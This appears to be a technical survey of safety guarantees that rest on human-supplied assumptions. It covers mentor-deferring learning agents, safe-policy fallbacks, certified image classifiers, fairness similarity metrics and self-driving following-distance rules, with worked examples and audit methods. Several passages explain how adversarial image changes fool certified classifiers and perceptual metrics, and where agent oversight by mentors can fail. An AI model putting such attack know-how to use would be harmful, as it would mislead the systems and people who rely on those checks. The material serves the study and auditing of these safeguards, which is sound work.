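Suppose a doctor leaves 3 mm spots alone but orders a biopsy for anything larger, and skipping that biopsy adds 0.3 to the patient's chance of catastrophe. The inequality then requires an L of at least 3 per millimetre at 3.1 mm, 30 at 3.01 mm and 300 at 3.001 mm, so no single value covers every size above 3 mm. An agent that has learned to leave 3 mm spots alone may treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar and not ask for help, so the patient gets no biopsy.

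Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. But whoever builds that encoding must already know about the jump, which is the kind of knowledge the agent was supposed to get from the mentor. The agent also has to calculate the distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call "a major open problem".

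### When the mentor errs

Because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, an agent that copies a mistake the doctor makes consistently still satisfies it. Occasional slips are a different problem, because the proof assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. Suppose a tired doctor tells the agent to leave a dangerous spot alone, and the agent stores this answer. Whenever its learned rule later proposes leaving a similar spot alone, the agent finds the stored case nearby and does not ask, even though the doctor would probably have answered correctly this time. One slip can therefore affect many patients. But the learned rule also draws on many other answers, so it may propose a biopsy instead.

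Experiments in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) suggest that the harm from an expert's errors depends on their type. Agents at worst learned nothing from an expert who made random mistakes, but an expert who usually misled them left them worse off than having no information, because they came to believe they were in a different world from the actual one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does not use a declared distance between situations. Real rewards in its model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very bad reward of −L (a different L from the one above). After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects little gain from anything new and cannot rule out a huge loss. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below, and also at random times for exploration.

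Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause a bad event, if a short enough program can recognise that event. The proof allows the agent to cause the event after a mentor has done so. A larger L gives some protection against a mentor's mistake. If L is 100 times the proof's minimum, mentors must have caused the event at least nine times before the agent's own policy can cause it. But a larger L also makes the agent avoid more new things that would have been beneficial.

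No computer can run this agent exactly, so any real version would have to use a learned approximation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that an approximation makes the same decision as the exact agent about whether to defer when the expected value differs from the threshold by more than (L+1)b + ζ, where b bounds the error in the learned predictions and ζ bounds the error in planning. With L = 99, b = 0.01 and perfect planning, this margin is 1, so the two agents may disagree whenever the value is between −2 and 0. Raising L to guard against mentors' slips therefore requires more accurate predictions to keep the margin the same.

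### Starting from a safe policy

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so designers cannot list its safe states and actions one by one. They can instead supply a safe policy, a rule that chooses an action in every state but may be slow or clumsy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with such a policy and learns a better one. The starting policy can come from a simulator or recorded data.

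SOOPER must keep the expected total cost of an episode within a budget. Costs represent harm, such as hitting an obstacle, and later costs count for less. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 10 and a robot car has already incurred a cost of 4, it takes the proposed action when the forecast is 5 but switches to the safe policy when the forecast is 7. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the safe policy takes over earlier in unfamiliar situations.

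Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires a starting policy that meets the budget under every model of the robot that the designer considers possible. If the policy comes from a simulator, these are all the models that differ from the simulator by no more than the stated gap between simulator and reality. The designer must also supply Lipschitz bounds for the robot's movements, rewards and costs, and the norm bound B that makes SafeOpt hard to use.

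If the stated gap is too small, the fallback may be unsafe. Suppose the real tyres have less grip than any of the designer's models allow, and the safe policy incurs a cost of 12 per episode instead of the predicted 8. The car then exceeds its budget of 10 even if it follows the safe policy from the start. More data would improve the forecast, but SOOPER would have no safer policy to switch to.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policies under the wrong dynamics, and SOOPER still met its constraints throughout learning. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. In five training runs, it stayed within the limit on average and roughly doubled the starting policy's reward. This practical version estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so its success does not show that designers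 can state the bounds in the proof. SOOPER also needs someone to reset the robot after each episode. Its budget limits average cost, which is weaker than ASE's guarantee of no dangerous action.

### Declaring beforehand or asking during operation

Another person can check a declared safe set or starting policy before the system acts, but the designer has to anticipate conditions such as wind. A mentor only has to judge the case at hand, and questions about concrete cases are usually easier to answer well. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentor needs to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every catastrophic one. The designer of a safe set, by contrast, has to vouch for every member of it.

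Asking a mentor takes time, however. A doctor can look at an X-ray the next morning, but the race car in Wendl and colleagues' experiment chose an action 60 times a second, too fast for any human mentor to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) notes that mentors can also be too expensive to use at scale, and replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which the agent uses when an input looks too unfamiliar. The method has a guarantee when inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn. The method also requires abstaining to be harmless, and someone has to declare beforehand that it is. Abstaining may be harmless for a trading program but not for a car on a motorway.

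Plaut and colleagues' agent still needs one declaration before it starts, the distance between states, which it uses to decide when to ask questions. A wrong distance causes the same kind of harm as a wrong Δ in ASE. The agent treats a dangerous situation as familiar, so it does not ask the question that would have exposed the error.

### What could audit each input

Some of these inputs are much easier to check than others.

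| Input | Possible audit | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safe set Z₀ | Someone other than the designer tries each listed action repeatedly, with protection | Rare failures, and wear after the test |
| Outcome matching α | A reviewer goes through the matched outcomes, starting with the harmful ones | Outcomes that nobody listed |
| Distance Δ | Trials of the real task with protection, compared with practice | Differences that the protection removes |
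| Smallest probability τ | Accident records from similar systems | Events too rare to be in the records |
| Distance between states | The mentor answers separately for pairs of states that the encoding places close together | Jumps between pairs that nobody tried |
| Mentor's answers | Cases with known outcomes, mixed in with the agent's questions | Errors on new kinds of case |
| Safe starting policy | Repeated runs on the real system | Situations that the policy does not reach by itself |

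An auditor could check Δ for the tightrope by hanging a net under the high rope and counting falls. To keep the risk of a fall below 1% over a 1,000-step walk, the chance of falling must be about 1 in 100,000 per step. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 steps without a fall, and the net must not shelter the rope. The auditor could also ask riggers, "In 10,000 steps on each rope, how many more falls would you expect on the high one?" and score their answers on pairs of ropes with known fall rates. Few riggers could tell from experience whether a fall rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

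The mentor algorithm produces some audit data as it runs, because it also asks the mentor random questions in familiar situations, where the agent acts on its own rule. An auditor can compare the agent's actions with the mentor's answers. If the auditor finds no disagreement in 3,000 random checks in familiar situations, they can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement there is below 1 in 1,000. In the published algorithm, the agent carries out its own action in familiar situations even if the mentor has just shown a different one. A practical version should presumably follow the mentor, at least when the two disagree about something dangerous.

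An auditor could also check the doctor's answers with seed questions, using old X-rays for which later biopsies settled the diagnosis. Showing the same X-ray twice, some weeks apart, would test whether the doctor is as consistent as the proof assumes. To test the encoding, the auditor could choose pairs of cases on either side of a cut-off in medical guidelines, where the right action is most likely to change abruptly. For images, the encoding would also have to match people's judgments of which ones are similar.

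A safe starting policy is easier to test because the auditor can run it as a whole. With 128 runs, the number Wendl and colleagues used for most of their cost estimates, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true average cost exceeds the measured average by at most 11% of the largest possible cost per run. But these runs begin from the usual starting positions. During learning, the safe policy may have to take over mid-corner, at a speed it would never have reached on its own. SOOPER relies on its forecast to switch in time, so the auditor would also have to test handovers from such states. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a similar concern about human mentors, who may inherit a situation created by someone else's actions.

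## Certified image classifiers and people's judgements of similarity

The tightrope algorithm depends on someone's claim that two actions have similar effects, and certified image classifiers depend on the claim that a slightly altered picture still shows the same thing. Researchers developed certificates because attackers can fool ordinary classifiers with changes too small for people to notice.

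A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε (epsilon) of a given one. Most research on certificates uses the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the three-pixel images (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.5) differ by 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so their distance is 0.3. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives the same distance as changing only one pixel by 0.3.

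A toy classifier shows how one proof can cover infinitely many images. Suppose it subtracts the second pixel from the first and answers "3" if the result is positive and "5" otherwise. For the first image above, the result is 0.8. If no pixel changes by more than 0.3, the first pixel is still at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.4, so the result is at least 0.2 and the answer is still "3". Some methods for real networks compute such ranges for every layer. Others build the network from layers that never enlarge the difference between two inputs, which gives the whole network a known Lipschitz bound.

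The proof establishes that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within ε of the original. Whoever chooses the distance measure and ε supplies the judgement that this is the right behaviour, by asserting that all those images have the same correct label.

### Changing a digit within the certified distance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested that assertion in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was then the only vision task on which classifiers could withstand sizeable changes. Some classifiers had certificates for ε = 0.4, which allows a black pixel to change from 0 to 0.4 and a white one from 1 to 0.6. That is enough to fade one stroke of a digit and sketch in another.

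Their program took an image of a digit, searched for a similar-looking image of a different digit, and rotated or shifted the second image slightly so that the two lined up. It then moved the first image's pixels towards the second's as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. They judged ordinary digits reliably, all agreeing on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit.

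| Method of alteration | ε | Images that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

They gave the same images to a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test images under any attack that made changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at ε = 0.4, the classifier's answers matched the original labels 96 times but people's labels only 63 times. So on at least 33 of these images, it gave the original label when people said that label had become wrong. On the images altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses among the ten digits would.

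### How a sound proof led to wrong answers

Tramèr and colleagues found no mistake in the proof, and the classifier's answers hardly changed, as guaranteed. But the 87% figure counts an answer as correct if it matches the original image's label, so it measures accuracy only if no permitted change turns one digit into another.

If ε is so large that an altered image within it shows a different digit, a classifier that was right about the original must get the altered image wrong, because the certificate proves that it gives both images the same label. P(unsafe | not A) is therefore 1 for such images, whereas a tightrope walker with a wrong Δ might still get across. The formula for overall risk used 1 only as a cautious upper limit.

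Training for robustness also made classifiers worse on these images. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary classifier matched people's labels on 33% of the images they had relabelled, while two of the robust classifiers matched them on none. These percentages come from few images, but every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one at both values of ε.

A smaller ε reduces the problem but leaves the classifier unprotected against larger harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and one with faint random noise over the whole picture. Both are equally far from the original in ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. A certificate wide enough to cover the noise would therefore require the classifier to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

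They also prove that a distance without this defect is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Suppose every image of a goldfinch were closer to every other goldfinch image than to an image of anything else, and the same held for every other class. A program with one labelled example of each class could then classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

### What has replaced a fixed distance

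A certificate can use an imperfect distance if ε is small enough that no change within it alters the image's meaning. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends fixed distances on roughly these grounds, arguing that withstanding small changes is a minimum requirement wherever security matters, and that proofs end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence.

The first argument fails for ε = 0.4 on MNIST, because a classifier that always agreed with people would not meet the requirement. It can also fail at much smaller limits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the common limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They attacked their best classifier and showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated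 that the original label no longer fit about 10% of attacked images.

Other researchers have tried to measure distance in a way that is closer to how people see it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaced pixel distance with a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. A later measure, DreamSim, was trained on people's judgements of which of two images was more like a third. But Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that such networks are themselves open to attack. An attacker can look for an image that the network rates as close to the original but in which people see something else. *LipSim* (2023) offers a perceptual measure with a proof that small changes to an image can't alter the measure's ratings much, but the size of those changes is again defined by ℓ2 distance.

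Muthukumar and colleagues instead let the permitted change depend on the image and on the direction of the change. They draw lines from an image towards training images with other labels, and measure how far an alteration moves along each line as a fraction of the distance at which the label changes. If the label changes after 10 units, an alteration that moves 4 units along the line scores 0.4. A much larger alteration at right angles to every line scores 0. Heavy blur or noise can therefore count as safe while an equally large change towards another class does not. People supply labels rather than distances, so the measure can miss a change of meaning that the training images don't represent.

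*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies classifiers against changes to an image generator's internal settings and against flips of named concepts that the classifier uses, rather than against changes to pixels. Both kinds of certificate rely on randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies and uses the size of the majority to prove that no change below a certain size can overturn the vote. Someone still has to judge which concepts can flip without changing the right answer. For a bird classifier, a different background may be harmless, but a different beak shape may mean a different species.

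None of these has replaced the fixed distance. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers only ℓ∞ and describes this as standard for training certified classifiers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than the proofs provide, and that this mismatch can itself create a security risk.

### Asking people which cases are alike

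Research on fair decisions has gone further in collecting similarity relations from people. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the rule that a system should treat similar people similarly. They wrote it as a Lipschitz condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most 0.1. Dwork and colleagues assumed that d existed and left open where it would come from.

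Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes learning a measure of similarity between people from a fair-minded judge. People find it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so the judge mostly answers questions of the form "Is a closer to b or to c?" The analyst picks a reference person r and uses the answers to rank everyone by distance from r. The judge then gives numerical distances for a few people along the ranking. For 1,000 people, this takes roughly 10,000 comparisons and a few dozen numerical distances, whereas asking about every pair would take 499,500 numerical distances.

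The ranking gives a lower limit on the distance between any two people. If x is 0.5 from a reference person r and y is 0.2 from r, then x and y are at least 0.3 apart. They could be further apart, so the analyst repeats this with other reference people and keeps the largest lower limit for each pair. An underestimate is safe for fairness because it only makes the system treat two people more alike than it has to.

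For image certificates, underestimating the distance between two images is dangerous. If the distance assigned to a 3 and a 5 is too small, the pair may fall within ε, and the classifier then has to give both the same answer. An analyst who reused Ilvento's cautious distances for image certificates could repeat the MNIST error.

### How far judges agree

Ilvento assumes a single judge, or several who always agree, whose opinions are consistent and don't change. One version of the method allows limited errors and answers of "too close to call". The work is theoretical and includes no study of real judges.

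Three other studies asked people about defendants from Broward County, Florida. The defendants' records come from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending to help US judges decide on bail.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asked whether both defendants in a pair should get the same prediction. Their framework also lets people answer that one person should do at least as well as the other. It doesn't require the answers to fit any distance measure, so a student could say that A and B should get the same prediction, and B and C should too, but not A and C.

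The students' views differed greatly in how much they conflicted with accurate prediction. Without any fairness constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the time. The model could largely satisfy some students' constraints with little loss of accuracy, but for other students, its error rose steadily towards 50% as it came closer to obeying their constraints. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference. Among students who chose about 16 constraints, the error still varied by nearly eight percentage points.

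Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, learned a distance between defendants without asking people how similar the defendants were. They recruited 29 people who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed their quality checks. Participants rated how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend, on a five-point scale, and said whether they would grant bail. The distance was fitted so that defendants with similar ratings were close together.

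This uses the kind of data that institutions already have, but equal risk ratings did not lead to equal bail decisions. Among defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one participant granted bail to 76.5% and at least one other granted it to none. Two defendants can also have the same risk for quite different reasons, which a single rating doesn't record.

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates the question of which defendants are similar from that of how much their scores may differ. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, answering "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

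Shah fitted a distance to the majority votes and used it to select pairs for a second study. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged whether the gap between two risk scores was acceptable for 200 pairs of defendants from the corresponding group. Agreement was lower, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.43. By one summary, the middle half of the Black respondents set their limits from 0.02 to 0.10, and the middle half of the white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178. The difference between the two groups' medians could easily be due to chance.

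Respondents in the second study were told that each pair had already been confirmed as similar in the first. In fact the pairs were chosen using the fitted formula, which at the edge of its range gives only an even chance that a majority would call a pair similar. Some respondents may have rejected a gap because they believed other people had already judged the pair similar.

When judges disagree about which people are similar, an analyst can try to satisfy all of them, but Shah shows that this can require much larger changes to people's scores than satisfying one judge. Suppose five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the scores of similar people may differ by at most 0.05. One judge considers the first person similar to the second and the third similar to the fourth. Another considers the second similar to the third and the fourth similar to the fifth. Satisfying either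 judge alone requires moving scores by at most 0.1. Satisfying both links all five people in a chain, so the gap between the first and last must shrink from 1 to 0.2, which means moving each of those two scores by 0.4.

Small errors in the distance can matter just as much. If the distance between two people with scores of 0 and 1 is just within the limit for similarity, both scores have to move by 0.475, but neither has to move if the distance is just over the limit.

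### Checking a similarity relation

Fairness judgements have no known answers to score people against, but an auditor can test a similarity relation by checking whether people agree with what it implies about fairness. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) selected 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants whom a similarity function rated as highly similar but a prediction model had placed in different risk classes. They asked 234 people whether the different predictions were fair. If the function matched people's idea of similarity, most answers should have been "unfair".

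People answered "fair" in 56% of the 3,276 judgements. Nguyen and colleagues used the test mainly to compare features, and found that also showing race, sex or age did not significantly change the answers. But the overall figure is evidence against the function itself. In one pair, the defendants had the same number of arrests, but one had one previous conviction and the other had two. Some participants may have considered this a real difference. Others may simply have trusted the model.

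Similarity questions about images are quick to ask. In *AlignFace* (2026), 78 online participants gave 8,880 judgements of which of two faces looked more like a third, with each participant typically taking under 25 minutes. The researchers used easy screening questions and attention checks to catch careless answers. Such comparisons rank images by similarity, but they don't show where in that ranking the right label changes, which determines a safe ε.

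Tramèr and colleagues' labelling question, in effect "Which digit is this?", addresses that directly. The choice of images then matters more than the number of judges. An auditor could add random noise of size ε to 300 digits, find that people still read every one correctly, and be 95% confident that such noise changes the meaning of fewer than 1% of digits. But an attacker would not choose changes at random. At ε = 0.4, the program changed the meaning of 37% of its digits, while a person with an image editor changed 88%. An auditor who relied on the program alone would have greatly underestimated how many digits could be changed.

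## Assumptions about other drivers in self-driving safety rules

A self-driving car shares the road with drivers its designers know nothing about, so any proof of its safety has to assume limits on what those drivers will do. Even with such assumptions, a proof cannot rule out every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway has no escape if the car beside it swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to prove the narrower claim that a car never causes a collision. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted a proof because showing the same thing by test driving would take billions of miles.

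The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It covers following another car, changing lanes, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. In each case the self-driving car may assume that other road users stay within stated limits, which people supply as input to the model.

### The following distance

The rule for following another car allows for one worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car takes a moment to react, and may be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps only moderately. The minimum gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

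d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- **vᵣ and v_f** are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- **ρ** (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- **a** is the most the rear car will accelerate during the response time.
- **b_min** is the least braking the rear car will apply after that.
- **b_max** is the hardest braking the front car will apply.

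Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m before it brakes and 60.5 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m, so the required gap is 56.5 m.

The proof is by induction. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, it is just long enough for a worst-case stop. The rear car must then respond as assumed in the formula, and keep braking until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. No collision can happen in the meantime, and the same argument applies the next time the gap gets too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated this proof with a theorem prover, software that checks every step.

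With the mathematics checked, δ is zero, as it was for LoSBO, and the remaining risk lies in the inputs.

### When the limits are wrong

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m and the required gap is 61.5 m. A car that keeps the certified 56.5 m is 5 m too close and, in the worst case, hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). The other inputs can hide such an error. If the rear car held a steady speed during its response time, it would need a gap of only 50 m and would stop with 6.5 m to spare.

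Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, and that the rear car cannot determine the front car's true limit. The table shows how much a more cautious b_max lengthens the gap between cars and reduces traffic capacity at 20 m/s. The traffic figures assume that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the gap in the second column.

| Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Gap if b_min = 4 | Gap if b_min = 3 | Cars per lane per hour |
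|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.5 m | 76.7 m | 1,170 |
| 10 | 61.5 m | 81.7 m | 1,080 |
| 12 | 64.8 m | 85.0 m | 1,030 |
| Unlimited | 81.5 m | 101.7 m | 830 |

An error about the car's own brakes is more dangerous than one about the car in front. If the car's minimum braking, b_min, is really 3 m/s² instead of 4, the certified gap is 20 m too short, and the car could hit the one in front at up to 11 m/s.

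Ice greatly increases the gap a car must keep from the one ahead. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s, with braking measured in g (9.8 m/s²). If the front car brakes at no more than 1 g and the rear car at no less than 0.6 g, the rear car needs a gap of 40.5 m. Removing the limit on the front car's braking adds 32 m. Reducing the rear car's braking to 0.05 g, as on ice, adds 655 m. Intel funded this work, and an Intel employee co-wrote the paper.

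Koopman and colleagues list many ways the assumptions can fail. Owners fit better brakes and tyres, which shortens the front car's stopping distance, while overheating or a splash from a puddle weakens the rear car's brakes. The front car may have a clear track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. Their other examples include a lorry that spilled slime eels across a road and a falling boulder, which can stop a car faster than any brakes.

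They also found a gap in the original analysis. The proof assumes that b_max is larger than b_min, so that the cars are closest when both have stopped. If a car with b_min = 8 follows a lorry with b_max = 4, and the other values are the same as before, the original formula requires a distance of only 1.25 m. At that distance, the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving. The corrected formula requires 7.5 m.

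To handle varying conditions, they divide driving into many narrow sets of conditions, such as flat dry road or icy hills, each with its own limits and proof. The car then has to recognise which set applies. The doubt q becomes the probability that it has chosen the wrong one, for example by treating a frozen bridge as merely wet. This allows short gaps on good roads, but it helps only if the car can detect the ice before it needs to brake.

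### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the limits. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, addressed part of the problem in IEEE 2846-2022. This standard lists the assumptions that developers must consider in models of safe driving.

An overview of the nearly final draft of IEEE (2022) lists these assumptions by situation. A car following another must assume a limit on how hard the road user in front will brake. If there is also a road user behind, the car must assume limits on that road user's acceleration and response time, and a minimum for how hard they will brake. Beside other traffic, it must assume limits on the other road users' sideways speed and acceleration. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the limits include walking or running speed and how quickly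 the person can turn.

The standard gives these limits as symbols without numbers. They must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition includes no minimum rate, so the developer has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before the limits can exclude it, unless a regulator has already done so. The developer has a wide range of values to choose from. In a literature review that accompanied the standard, pedestrians' speeds at junctions ranged from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter.

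The overview found only two precedents in regulation. German rules let a self-driving car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automatic lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but that figure concerns the automated car's own braking.

Developers' own values come from less formal sources. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the notes to its RSS software, takes its values of 4 and 8 m/s² for b_min and b_max from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. It also says that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and that all its values are suggestions open for discussion.

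Intel chose its limit on sideways acceleration so that cars in adjacent lanes could pass each other. Two cars 2 m wide, centred in lanes 3 m wide, each have half a metre to the lane boundary. If a car can accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s² for a response time of 2 s and then straighten at 0.8 m/s², it drifts exactly half a metre. With a higher limit, the rule would not allow the cars to pass. This is a good reason to want drivers to stay below 0.2 m/s², but it isn't evidence that they do.

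IEEE has since added IEEE 3321-2024, which gives guidance on finding and validating values, and approved 2846a-2025, an amendment to the standard. In 2026 its working group still listed the amendment as awaiting publication. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it expressly does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Checking the limits against recorded driving

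Drivers brake on public roads every day, so an auditor can look for violations of an assumed braking limit in recordings. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) did this for the IEEE assumptions in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*. They used almost three hours of drone video from a German university campus, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and took the highest value in each situation as the limit.

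In 328 cases of one car following another, the front car never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². Using that figure as b_max in the 20 m/s example reduces the required gap to zero under the original formula and to 6 m under the corrected one. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it at a relative speed of about 10 m/s. The recordings probably contained no emergency stop, and b_max matters most in emergencies. Even in ordinary driving, the next similar case has about a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding the maximum from these 328.

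The same recordings show that a car can exceed a limit without defeating the limit's purpose. Among 2,832 cases of vehicles passing alongside, the highest sideways acceleration was 1.18 m/s², about six times Intel's limit. But the highest sideways speed was 0.31 m/s, below the 0.4 m/s a car would reach by accelerating at Intel's limit for 2 s, so the strong accelerations must have been brief. An auditor should also compare how far cars drift sideways during the response time, since that distance determines whether they touch.

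Larger datasets have a different problem. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) counted road users who accelerated or braked at more than 6 m/s².

| Dataset (training part, where divided) | Road users | Share beyond 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 8.1 million | 11.66% |
| Lyft | 40.9 million | 9.57% |
| nuPlan | 12.9 million | 1.32% |
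| DeepUrban | 0.9 million | 0.00% |

Drivers do not differ this much between datasets. Some Lyft vehicles appear to travel at almost 100 m/s, which Kurenkov and colleagues attribute to noise. DeepUrban was recorded by drones, which track vehicles more precisely than sensors on a moving car. Calculating acceleration from positions also magnifies small errors. At ten frames a second, a 3 cm error in one position produces an apparent acceleration of 6 m/s². An auditor who trusted the Argoverse figure might therefore reject a sound limit. The DeepUrban figure is rounded to zero, so about 45 road users could still have exceeded the limit.

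Other researchers have used recordings to tune RSS. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated it on 200 incidents in Shanghai in which a car cut in, and Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, used driving data from Los Angeles. Calibration finds values that make the model perform well on recorded traffic, but a safety proof needs values that other drivers will almost never exceed.

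Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested RSS on 6,146 recorded cases of car following in Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes. Adding RSS to two automated driving controllers made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they were with human drivers. This is good evidence that the rule is useful, but it provides little information about b_max. Even if no front car in the 223 near-crashes had braked harder than 8 m/s², an auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.3% of front cars in near-crashes do so.

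The auditor would need about 3,000 emergency stops without a violation to bring that figure below 1 in 1,000. An analyst could supplement the data by asking brake engineers, "Of 1,000 emergency stops on a dry road, in how many would the car brake harder than 8 m/s²?" Test-track results for particular models would provide seed questions, but they would not cover worn tyres or home-made modifications.

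### A limit on behaviour or a rule about blame

Critics object that RSS keeps cars too far apart. Intel calculates that at 50 km/h, with a response time of 2 s, RSS requires a gap of about 40 m if the rear car does not accelerate and 80 m if it might accelerate at 4 m/s². German drivers customarily leave 25 m. Ahn and Kim's *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* also derives shorter gaps from recordings of German motorways. But those recordings contained no accidents, so they cannot show that the shorter gaps would be enough in an emergency.

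Hassanin and colleagues shortened the required gap by replacing the maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier. In the 20 m/s example, a car known to be holding a steady speed would need 45 m instead of 56.5 m. Intel considered and rejected a similar change, partly because the software would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as on a downhill slope.

The developers mainly reply that some compromise is unavoidable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a car that had to avoid hitting the vehicle in front under all circumstances would have to assume that vehicle could brake as hard as any in the world. It describes the limits as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Mobileye compares them to speed limits, which countries set according to local conditions. *Vision Zero* (2019) adds that smoother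 braking can keep the same guarantee, provided everyone follows the rules.

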